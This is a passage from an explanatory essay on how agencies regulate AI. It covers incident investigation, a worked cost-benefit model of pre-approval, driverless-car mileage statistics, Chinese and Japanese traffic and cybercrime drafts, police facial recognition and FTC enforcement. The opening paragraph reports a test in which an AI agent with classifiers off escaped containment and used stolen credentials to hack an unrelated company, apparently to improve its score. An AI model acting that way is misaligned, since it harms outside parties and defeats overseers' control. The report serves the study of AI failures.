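Investigators need data about the failure and the expertise to interpret it, and the people they question need protection from blame. Hilbert describes a test in which a company ran an AI agent with its safety classifiers switched off to measure its raw hacking ability. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, apparently to get a better score. The intrusion lasted four and a half days, and a record of roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions survived. Without that record,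 investigators might have established that a break-in occurred but found no evidence that the agent was trying to raise its test score.

Another of Hilbert's cases shows why expertise matters. An American healthcare algorithm offered extra care in a way that left Black patients sicker than white ones. Its designers had used past healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. This choice probably broke no rule in an obvious way, and only someone who understands how such systems learn would see that it caused the bias.

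An agency that also issues fines will find it difficult to keep its investigations free from blame, because an engineer's honest answer may become evidence against the employer. Investigation also depends on officials hearing about failures, and Hilbert points out that no system yet tracks AI harms, so every count is a minimum. Investigators must usually rely on somebody else to act on their findings. Officials also learn nothing from investigation until something has gone wrong, which is tolerable when the harm is a broken leg but much less so when it is a pandemic.

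### An invented example of the trade-off

The figures in this example are invented. An agency is deciding whether companies must wait for a review before they release a new driving system. There is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe (p = 0.1). An unsafe system does 2 units of harm a day (h = 2) and stays on the road for 100 days before someone withdraws it (T = 100). Review catches 80% of unsafe systems (q = 0.8). It takes 60 days (D = 60), and each day of waiting deprives the public of 0.25 units of benefit (b = 0.25), for instance in journeys that people could not make. The agency gives harm a weight of w relative to delay.

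Pre-approval pays when

w × q × p × h × T > b × D

The left side is the harm that review prevents on average, and the right side is the loss from waiting. For a neutral agency, with w = 1, the harm prevented is 0.8 × 0.1 × 2 × 100 = 16 and the loss from delay is 0.25 × 60 = 15, so review is just worthwhile. For a safety regulator that counts harm double, the harm prevented rises to 32, and review is clearly worthwhile. For an industry ministry that counts harm at half, it falls to 8, so the ministry allows the system onto the road without review.

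Mission acts like w. All three agencies agree on every fact, and they still choose different rules.

| Agency | Weight on harm (w) | Harm prevented by review | The same, if investigation halves T | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulator | 2 | 32 | 16 | 15 |
| Neutral agency | 1 | 16 | 8 | 15 |
| Industry ministry | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 15 |

The fourth column shows the effect of an investigation unit that finds faults quickly enough to get unsafe systems withdrawn after 50 days instead of 100. The neutral agency no longer needs pre-approval, and the safety regulator still wants it, but only by 16 to 15. A credible behavioural mandate would also lower p, because developers who fear a penalty take more care. If it halved the share of unsafe systems to 5%, the neutral agency's comparison would again be 8 against 15. If review took 30 days, the loss from delay would be 7.5, and even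 the industry ministry would accept a review.

Under the formula, a neutral agency that thinks 20% of systems are unsafe gets 32, the same as the safety regulator that thinks 10% are. An outsider who sees only the licence scheme therefore cannot tell whether it reflects a safety mission or a higher estimate of risk. The agency's published risk estimates, if any, would help.

The formula omits, among other things, the cost of reviewers and the safe systems they wrongly reject. The most serious omission is that harm may continue after a system is withdrawn. A recall mostly ends the danger from a faulty car, but it does nothing about a model that anyone has been able to download, or one that has already helped someone spread a disease.

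### How many miles would prove a car safe

The invented q of 0.8 assumes that reviewers can recognise an unsafe system before the public uses it. They usually cannot do this for deaths, the outcome people care about most, because fatal crashes are rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how much driving it would take to tell. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

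If a driverless car is exactly as deadly as that average, its chance of a death in any one mile is 0.0000000109, and its chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a car this dangerous would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The expression is very close to e to the power of −0.0000000109n. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

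A fleet that does so without a death has shown only that it is probably no worse than the average human driver. RAND estimated that proving a 20% improvement would take far more driving, 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises that estimate, and others by Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, for relying on a bell curve that is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

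*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but the calculation requires zero deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck the rider.

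Neither crash suggests that the software drove badly, but leaving them out would bias the comparison because the human average also includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Two deaths in 270 million miles is a rate of about 0.74 per 100 million, which is below the human figure, but with so few events the 95% upper limit is about 2.3, or twice the human figure. A fleet with two deaths would need about 578 million miles to pass RAND's test, and one with a single death would need about 435 million.

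Injury rates can be compared much sooner than death rates because injuries are about seventy times as common. RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without one. According to figures on Waymo's website in March 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, a difference of 544 crashes. Crashes with serious injuries or worse were down by 92%, or 35 crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 38. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall. It is reasonable to infer fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries, but these figures do not show it directly.

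All this evidence came from carrying passengers on public roads, so an authority that had required it before release would never have received it. An authority can instead require simulations, track tests and drives with a safety driver before release, then let the fleet grow as its record does. Software updates complicate even this approach, because a strict statistician would restart the mileage count with each significant new version. Reviewers have to judge whether an update is similar enough to the old software for the old miles to count.

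### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an AI approval system modelled on the FDA (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who developed the reputation theory of agencies, had already examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *An FDA for AI?* defines approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on experiments the developer must carry out.

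Carpenter and Ezell thought that simply copying the drug approval system would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm. Risks may spread beyond the original user, which rarely happens with a drug, and several companies may share the work of building and releasing one system. But Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests and experience with other AI rules might overcome some of these problems.

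Regulators can avoid the difficulty of defining the product by regulating the training run, which is expensive, lengthy and planned well ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plants must. Eventually, particular runs might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments do. The stages give regulators time to learn, but the approval stage would still require a test that works.

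Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, would place approval gates at training, release of a model's weights and public access through an interface. They expect American courts to accept such a scheme if Congress passes a new statute. They worry more that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The AI Now Institute adds that since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would have to spell out a new agency's powers.

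Approval can also change the agency that grants it. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicants paid for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates these fees with industry every five years and reports on whether it met its deadlines. In the invented example, this arrangement pushes the agency to shorten D, which is good up to a point, but it could also lower w. An agency with a safety mission might gradually start to weigh delay much as an industry ministry does.

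Lorica (2026), who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria and decide that a model is safe enough. Lorica would rather apply existing laws sector by sector. One American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give this work to government scientists and security agencies, along with independent examiners inside the companies. The scientists and agencies would publish AI hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear sites and pathogens. It is less clear how anyone would reliably measure a model's level.

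Other proposals avoid a government licence. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standard-setting and audits, because AI companies already have internal safety systems and a new agency could fall under White House control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) suggested in July that the industry and the administration might converge on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, now proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would produce an estimate of h without a disaster, although its accuracy would depend on the scenarios.

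Much of the disagreement is about two quantities in the formula: the share of unsafe systems that review catches and the size of the harm. If review catches only 10% of unsafe systems, the neutral agency's 16 falls to 2, and pre-approval is worthwhile only if the harm is at least seven and a half times as large as in the example. People who fear a catastrophe think it could be thousands of times as large, in which case even a poor test is worth 60 days. Critics doubt that today's tests catch even 10% of the dangers that matter, and a licence based on a useless test could make things worse by persuading buyers that a model is safe.

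## Judging AI rules written by police

Much police work concerns a person who has broken a rule where someone could see it. When a police ministry writes a rule for AI, it has to fit a machine into that routine. A reader can see how it has done so by asking whom the draft treats as the offender, what counts as a violation, what evidence settles a dispute, and what the draft leaves out. The omissions deserve as much attention as the text, because police drafters have little reason to think about harms that would never bring an officer to the scene.

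### China's draft traffic law

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, published its own proposal for a new Road Traffic Safety Law in 2021, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online register of the country's rules for self-driving cars. Its one provision on automated cars left the authorities to decide case by case how far the driver and the system's developer were responsible. The cabinet bill that reached the legislature in August 2026 has a nine-article chapter on automated cars and holds the maker or importer responsible for violations. A few days before the bill arrived, NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) had said it was unclear how much of the 2021 text would survive.

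It is therefore certain that the police wrote the 2021 proposal, and only likely that they wrote the bill. But Article 5 of the bill puts the police ministry in charge of road traffic safety nationwide, according to an unofficial English translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*. Under Article 103, the ministry and other departments would also write the detailed rules for testing whether automated cars obey traffic law and for handling their violations. The legislature took public comments until 26 September, and the bill was still a draft on 21 November. NPC Observer expects it to pass after three readings.

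Under the bill, who counts as the offender depends on whether the automated driving function was active at the time. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, defended this approach to 刘. Existing liability rules assume a driver who handles the car and can be at fault, so they make little sense when the system is driving. In practice the human will remain the offender in nearly every case. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) puts the penetration rate of L2 assistance among passenger cars at 70.5% this year, while the first L3 cars have only begun to run in designated areas. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guiding cases that hold drivers fully responsible after they switch on assistance, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving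 assisted driving tech* (2026).

Another provision regulates internet platforms rather than people on the road. 法治日报 reported that platforms may not use algorithms to force their workers to break traffic rules, or to tolerate it when they do. The obvious target would be a delivery app that sets a time no rider could meet without running red lights.

A violation means a breach of the traffic rules, much as it does for a human driver. That definition works well for a single car but less well for software that many cars share. Suppose an update makes 3,000 cars misread a new bus-lane sign on the same morning. A traffic officer would see 3,000 violations where an engineer would see one fault. Fines might punish the maker but would not repair the cars, and some of the usual penalties, such as losing a driving licence, have no equivalent for a company. Article 97 holds the maker responsible but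 sets no penalty.

Article 101 deals better with the bus-lane problem. It tells the police ministry to organise risk assessments of automated driving functions with the vehicle and transport departments. If a system is dangerous, the competent authorities must order the maker to suspend or stop its use, and to recall or repair the cars as the law requires. This is unexpected given the habits of traffic police. It may reflect the other departments' part in the drafting, or the ministry's own experience of writing vehicle standards. *China Proposes Stiffer Auto Safety Rules Targeting EV, Assisted Driving Risks* (Zhang, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the ministry had drafted a tougher general safety standard for vehicles that covered the risks of driver assistance.

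The bill's pre-approval requirement looks more like police work. The traffic-rule test, which a qualified testing body carries out when a maker applies to produce an automated car, is close to a driving test for the car. Officials published a draft standard for the test on 3 September, and it would take effect twelve months after they issue the final version. A separate mandatory standard, developed under the industry ministry, requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. A car can follow the traffic rules and still fall short of that standard. For example, a car that enters a junction on green without noticing that a lorry on the cross street is not going to stop has obeyed the signal, and a human driver who did the same might well escape a ticket.

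The bill puts the burden of proof on the maker and lets police retrieve a car's data after a crash. The weak point is that makers control the software and much of the data. Zheng Fei, an evidence scholar who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone (*China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, 2026) that car makers could switch off the system or tamper with it to avoid liability. Zheng wants clearer rules on how long makers must store data and how they must protect it. A mandatory standard for automated-driving data recorders took effect in January 2026, so investigators should at least have some data to retrieve.

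The largest gap is the handover from system to driver. Suppose an L3 car approaching a red light asks its driver to take over. The driver touches the wheel four seconds later, the system switches off, and the car crosses the line one second after that. If the only test is whether the function was active at the moment of the violation, the driver is the offender, although the system chose the speed and the driver had only one second to brake. A maker could reduce the violations attributed to it by designing the system to disengage early. An expert quoted by Yicai Global raised the same concern about systems that disengage moments before a crash, and expected later regulations and court decisions to settle it.

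Compensation is almost as unsettled. Article 97 covers only violations, although Yicai Global described the bill as making the manufacturer responsible for accidents. A victim's claim for damages would fall under the general rule, which makes "the motor vehicle party" pay for harm to a pedestrian and caps the payment at 10% if that party was not at fault. The chapter on automated cars does not identify this party when no human is driving. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that refers judges back to the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law on this question. The opinion preserves victims' right to sue the maker or seller over a defect and allows courts to demand complete driving records. Zheng Fei thinks the bill doesn't fully address criminal liability either.

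These gaps fit a police drafter's priorities fairly well. An officer at a crash needs to know whom to charge, and courts decide who pays afterwards. But compensation is hard to legislate, and the civil and product liability laws already cover part of it, so the gaps are weak evidence about the influence of police culture.

### China's draft cybercrime law

The draft Law on Cybercrime Prevention and Control shows more directly how police write rules, because the police ministry published it before the bargaining that a cabinet bill goes through. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* names the ministry as the primary drafter. The ministry released the text on 31 January 2026 and accepted public comments until 2 March. In mid-February, NPC Observer still listed the law as planned, with the text not yet before the legislature.

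China's draft cybercrime law treats AI mainly as a source of false or unlabelled content. Internet services and phone makers must promptly deal with unlabelled AI-generated material, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). Telecoms, internet and banking providers must also monitor their customers' behaviour and report problems to the police, including AI-generated "rumours" (Article 40).

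Most of the remaining duties help the police find a person. Human Rights Watch's *China*, a critique of the draft, lists them by article. Articles 11 to 13 consolidate existing requirements that customers register under their real names for phone, internet and bank accounts. Article 16 adds repeated identity checks when an account behaves abnormally, or in high-crime places and periods. Article 51 requires providers to give the police technical assistance and help with decryption. Fines for serious violations reach 5 million yuan (about US$725,000), 25 times the largest fine in the internet regulator's rules on human-like AI, and offenders can be detained for up to 15 days.

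The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the police worry about much the same content but approach it very differently. CAC requires a company to assess its chatbot and file a report before launch. The police draft focuses on who made the rumour, who passed it on and which company failed to report it. Neither summary of the draft mentions a duty to design image generators to be harder to misuse.

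CMS presents the draft as a further step in strengthening China's domestic rules against cybercrime and its cooperation with other countries, after China joined a United Nations convention on the subject in October 2025. Human Rights Watch accepts that fraud, child sexual abuse material and illicit payments are legitimate targets, and that many of the powers already exist in other Chinese laws. It objects that the draft formalises these powers while leaving the offences vague. Terms such as "disseminating false information" and "disrupting online order" could cover ordinary speech, and the police could put people on a list that bars them from services as basic as a SIM card, with no clear way to get off it.

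The reporting duty makes the vagueness worse, because the platform bears the risk if it doesn't report. Suppose someone posts a picture of a flooded underground station during a real flood. The platform suspects that AI made the picture but cannot tell whether the station is under water. It will report the user, as will its competitors, because reporting takes little effort and failing to report a rumour could have serious consequences for the platform. The draft could reduce this pressure by defining a rumour as a statement that the user knew to be false, or by protecting a platform that made a reasonable check.

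### Japan's police permit

Japan's police chose mostly pre-approval. The National Police Agency prepared an amendment to the Road Traffic Act that took effect on 1 April 2023 and allowed L4 vehicles onto public roads without a driver. Among other steps, the operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, a small panel of citizens that oversees the prefectural police.

| Step | Who decides | What they examine |
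|---|---|---|
| Vehicle approval | Transport ministry | Whether the driving system meets safety standards, and on what routes, at what speeds and in what weather it may drive itself |
| Operating permit | Prefectural public safety commission | The operator's plan for the service |
| Business licence, if passengers pay | Transport ministry | Whether the operator can run a bus or taxi service |

The commission can issue the permit only if the vehicle can drive at L4 and the plan stays within the transport ministry's conditions. It must also expect the operator to carry out its duties reliably and the service not to seriously obstruct other traffic. The service must carry people or goods in a way that benefits local residents. The commission has to consult the transport ministry about the vehicle and the local mayor about the benefit, so the police do not have to judge the software.

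The local-benefit requirement is odd in a traffic law. It makes sense for a village bus, but a privately owned car driving itself across town to pick up its owner would hardly qualify. Anyone who expected police to care only about order and safety would not have predicted this requirement.

Once the service is running, a supervisor must ride in the vehicle or watch it remotely. The law does not treat the supervisor as a driver, so they need no driving licence, but the operator must train them. After a crash, the operator must send someone to the scene and inform the police. The commission can order changes and can suspend or revoke the permit. A police station chief can also suspend it for up to 30 days without waiting for the commission. In effect, the permit holder replaces the driver as the offender and can lose the permit as a driver would lose a licence.

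The first permit went to a service in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui prefecture, where small carts carry passengers along a path of about two kilometres at no more than 12 kilometres an hour. The transport ministry approved the vehicle on 30 March 2023, the commission issued its permit on 11 May, and the service opened on 21 May. The government later said the whole process took about 11 months, and in 2024 it set a target of two months. The economy ministry, which promotes the industry, was among those pressing for faster reviews. The commission acted within six weeks of the vehicle approval, so the police permit does not seem to have caused most of the delay. An operator who blames the police permit for a slow launch may be waiting for engineers to review the vehicle.

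In October 2023 one of the Eiheiji carts touched an unattended bicycle beside the path. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped until March 2024. The developers traced the fault to gaps in the images used to train the camera software. The commission's review of an operating plan was never meant to find such gaps and would not have revealed them. Finding them is a job for investigators, and Japan now plans separate inquiries into crashes of automated vehicles.

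The police had practical reasons to choose a permit. Public safety commissions already issued driving licences, and police stations issued permits for unusual uses of the road. Since 2017, those permits had covered tests of remotely controlled cars. An L4 vehicle has no licensed driver, so the police could require a permit from the operator instead, using a procedure that officers knew. Japan could also have taken the approach in the Chinese bill, letting approved vehicles run and charging the maker with each violation.

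The Japanese and Chinese cases count against any simple link between police and behavioural mandates. Both forces turned to familiar procedures, but the Japanese police adapted licensing, while the Chinese ministry mainly adapted the handling of violations. Even where the Chinese bill requires pre-approval, its test resembles the driving examination that police already run. An agency's routine tasks therefore seem to predict its rule better than its general mission does. However, existing legal powers explain the Japanese choice about as well. The kind of service may also have mattered, since a permit suits a town that wants one bus route much better than a company that wants to sell a hundred thousand cars.

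### What a California officer can do

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because the car had no driver and their citation forms were designed for human drivers.

The notices of noncompliance that began on 1 July 2026 only partly solve that problem. Unlike a traffic ticket, a notice carries no fine, and any sanction depends on what the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides to do about the manufacturer's permit. Texas took a more direct approach in 2017, when its legislature made the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so that there is someone to cite.

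California's statute gives officers more immediate power in an emergency. Police and firefighters can send the manufacturer a message marking out an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the manufacturer must direct its robotaxis to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Officers have little control, though, over what happens to the company when one of its cars runs a red light.

Lawmakers wrote this statute and the DMV wrote the procedure, so police in California act as witnesses under rules they didn't write. This works well for judging whether a fleet is safe, because the DMV can compare notices from many cities and ask the manufacturer for its data. But the notices depend on officers being present, so a city that sends more patrols to the districts where robotaxis operate will produce more notices, even if the cars drive no worse. The DMV needs to compare notices with miles driven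 and, ideally, with how often the same officers stop human drivers.

The strongest sanction lies with the state. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to the Fortune article on Waymo's safety record. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

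The DMV has the power to bar Waymo because its permits set where driverless cars may operate. The California Highway Patrol polices the freeways, and its vehicles were the ones in the way, but it does not issue those permits. Another state body, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses paid rides. Reading "California barred Waymo" as a police decision would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about police culture.

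The episode does resemble police work in one respect, because the state acted on conduct without waiting for an injury. A regulator that looked only at crash rates might have done nothing, since Waymo's injury record was far better than that of human drivers. But a patrol officer would find a car that tries to pass a police roadblock alarming even if the company's cars rarely injure anyone, because officers at roadworks and crash scenes stand in the road with their backs to traffic.

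### Facial recognition, where police are the users

Rules on police use of facial recognition limit what the police's own officers may do, whereas traffic police regulate other people's vehicles.

British police forces use facial recognition in two main ways. Live facial recognition scans people walking past a camera and compares them with a watchlist. Retrospective searches compare a picture from a crime scene, such as a frame from a shop's camera, with police photographs. Parliament has not passed a statute dedicated to either use. Forces have relied instead on their general powers, data protection and human rights law, a government code for surveillance cameras and their own policies.

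In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's policies on facial recognition left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom the force had scanned, brought the case. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, responded in 2022 with national guidance that told forces to narrow those choices. But the guidance still came from a police body, and each force went on writing its own detailed policy.

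The government moved to change this in December 2025, when the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. The ministry asked when the police should be able to use them, who should authorise the more intrusive uses, and whether one body should oversee them all. The consultation closed in February 2026. In the same period the Home Office was expanding the use of the cameras. It had announced ten more vans for live facial recognition in August 2025, and in January 2026 it proposed to raise the number to fifty. A ministry that buys the vans and is judged on crime has a reason to write a permissive framework, even if it consults widely.

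A dispute about the match threshold for retrospective searches shows the conflict of interest. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and someone must decide how high the score has to be before an officer sees the match. A lower threshold finds more offenders but also returns more innocent people who look similar. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm used with the national police database. At one setting, it wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects.

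The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had learned of the bias the year before and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

The forces had a real argument for the lower threshold. Some of the matches lost at the higher one would have led to people who had committed serious crimes, and detectives know better than statisticians how useful a lead is and how easily an officer can rule out a wrong one. But the forces benefited from the lower threshold, while the harm fell on people the software confused with a suspect, who were more often Black or Asian and had no part in the decision. The police could have supplied the evidence about leads and let someone else set the threshold.

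Police expertise is strongest on matters that officers see and engineers do not. Officers know how a crash scene works before the cones are out and what drivers do when a traffic light fails. An engineer with a complete database of road signs may never have considered that when a patrol car weaves slowly across three lanes, everyone behind it should stay back. A traffic-rule test that police helped to write ought to include such cases, along with officers' hand signals. Police are less able to judge how often a rare failure will occur across a large fleet, because they see the failures but not the journeys that went well.

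The conflict of interest extends beyond facial recognition to rules that make other people's systems supply the police with information. Under Article 100 of the Chinese traffic bill, makers must provide the police with data needed for vehicle registration, violations, crash investigations and road traffic management. The first three uses concern a particular car or event, but traffic management could cover almost any journey, and a self-driving car's cameras film the pavement as well as the road. To settle who ran a red light, the police would need only a few seconds of recording from before and after it. If a police draft requires much more than that and doesn't limit how long officers may keep the data or what else they may use it for, the rule is also a surveillance tool.

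## Judging AI rules written by consumer protection agencies

Consumer protection agencies mostly handle cases in which someone bought or used a product and got less than the seller promised, or suffered a harm that the seller did not disclose. They usually enforce a broad ban on unfair or deceptive conduct that covers nearly every industry and mentions no technology. In the United States, this ban is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies to one company at a time.

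In a typical case, FTC staff investigate, often with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. The commissioners then vote on a complaint. Most companies settle by accepting an order that bans some practices and requires others, often for twenty years. A company that breaks its order risks a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

An FTC settlement order binds only the company that agreed to it. The agency can seek civil penalties from another company that knowingly copies a banned practice, but only if it decided the earlier case without a settlement. A settlement therefore serves as a warning to the rest of the industry, and law firms study it for clues about the next case.

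### What the ban catches and what it misses

A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choice. In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The FTC said the software was 53% accurate on ordinary text. The agency could compare that figure with the advertised one without deciding how accurate such software should be.

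In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to sell an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The firms' offence was deceiving their own customers about what the product did. The FTC would have needed a different case against a service that really did eavesdrop for advertisers.

Under the FTC Act, a practice can be unfair without any false statement. It is unfair if it causes, or will probably cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. This test covers much more than deception, but the agency has to prove the harm and weigh it against the benefits.

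In the earlier example of the empty car that ran a red light in low sun, the maker's advertising was honest, so there was no deception. The injured cyclist had bought nothing and may never have heard of the maker. The agency could bring an unfairness case only if it counted the cyclist as a consumer and could show that the maker had neglected a reasonable precaution. One way to check a consumer agency's draft is to assume that everything the company has said is true and see whom the rule still protects.

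### Rite Aid's false matches

In December 2023 the FTC charged Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, over facial recognition it had used in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The system compared shoppers with tens of thousands of pictures of suspected troublemakers, many of them poor stills from security cameras or employees' phones. It produced thousands of false matches and flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country. Staff acting on the alerts followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

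Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition* explains that the FTC's legal theory was unfairness. The facts fit the test well. A public accusation of shoplifting is a real injury, and customers could not avoid it because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged staff from mentioning it. The company could hardly argue that the benefits outweighed the injury, since by the FTC's account it had never checked the system's accuracy or tracked how often it was wrong.

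In its settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms it or others had built from them. If it uses a similar biometric system, it must tell people when it adds them to a database or acts against them, answer their complaints in writing, and stop if it cannot control the risks. For this one company, the order works much like a detailed statute on biometric surveillance. Rite Aid denied the allegations, according to Supermarket News, and because the case settled, no court ruled on the agency's theory.

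British police had judged the same kind of error mainly by the leads they would lose if they raised the match threshold. The FTC started with the person the software had mistaken for a thief. Neither approach sets an acceptable error rate, so even a shop that tests its cameras carefully cannot tell from this case how many false matches are too many.

### The 2024 sweep and the withdrawal of the Rytr order

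On 25 September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had promoted its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the chatbot properly, according to EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024). Three others involved Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, which sold schemes for earning money from online shops. Arnold & Porter (2024) judged that these four cases clearly fitted the FTC's tradition.

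DoNotPay paid $193,000 and accepted limits on what it could claim. The penalties were harsher for the operators of the online-shop schemes, who were permanently banned and ordered to hand over assets, according to an August 2025 update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024). In all four cases, the FTC acted because customers had paid for something the seller could not deliver.

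The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, among other things. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive other people, and that it was unfair to offer a tool that could produce reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy. It did not accuse Rytr of misleading its own customers. The order, approved in December 2024 over two dissents, banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews.

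A year later the FTC withdrew its Rytr order. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, had become chairman. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the complaint noted that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it never alleged that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of any. The tool also had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a customer to edit. Ferguson's dissent had argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers. The commission added that the order burdened AI innovation. The White House had told it in July 2025 to look for such orders.

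The legal argument was more than a pretext, since the dissents came ten months before the White House's instruction. It is fair to wonder what honest purpose a thousand reviews from one account could serve. The complaint would have been much harder to withdraw if it had traced a few of them to a shopping site. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* advises companies to expect the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a product unfair.

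The statute and the FTC's mission were the same in both years, so neither explains the reversal. The dissents in the agency's recent cases are worth reading for anyone forecasting what it will do, because a change of majority can turn them into policy.

### Why the FTC prefers cases to general rules

*Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, describes the agency as a "cop on the beat" that investigates and then sues. This self-image comes partly from a failed rule. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. A Washington Post editorial called the agency a "national nanny" and Congress cut back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. A 1975 law had already required the agency to hold special hearings before issuing a general rule on unfair or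 deceptive conduct. The FTC must also show that the conduct is widespread, which is difficult with a new technology.

The FTC can sometimes overcome these obstacles. In August 2024 it finished a general rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, less than two years after first asking the public about the idea. It already had a long record of cases on fake reviews, so it could define the offence and show that it was common. Legal procedure therefore explains only part of its preference for bringing cases over writing rules.

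A preference for cases over rules can also make refunds harder to obtain. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not recover customers' money under the provision it had used for decades. The agency has asked Congress to restore the power, but for now it can often obtain refunds only when a company has broken a specific rule. The online-shop schemes fell under an old rule on business opportunities, which helps explain why their operators had to give up assets.

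The agency can also issue a policy statement, which announces how it will interpret the ban but adds no binding duties. The FTC (2026) proposed one in July, saying it may be deceptive for AI companies to secretly steer their systems' answers towards ideological ends. It argues that federal law may override state laws that require such steering, and names Colorado's AI Act. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the proposal would extend deception from what companies say about a product to how they design a model. A presidential order of December 2025 had told the agency to write the statement, so the idea did not come from its casework.

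### Companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, make money from engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits (FTC, 2025). It used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The inquiry is the closest the FTC comes to investigating an incident, although it covers an industry rather than a single failure. In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025), Meador gave as a reason for the inquiry the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life after long conversations with ChatGPT.

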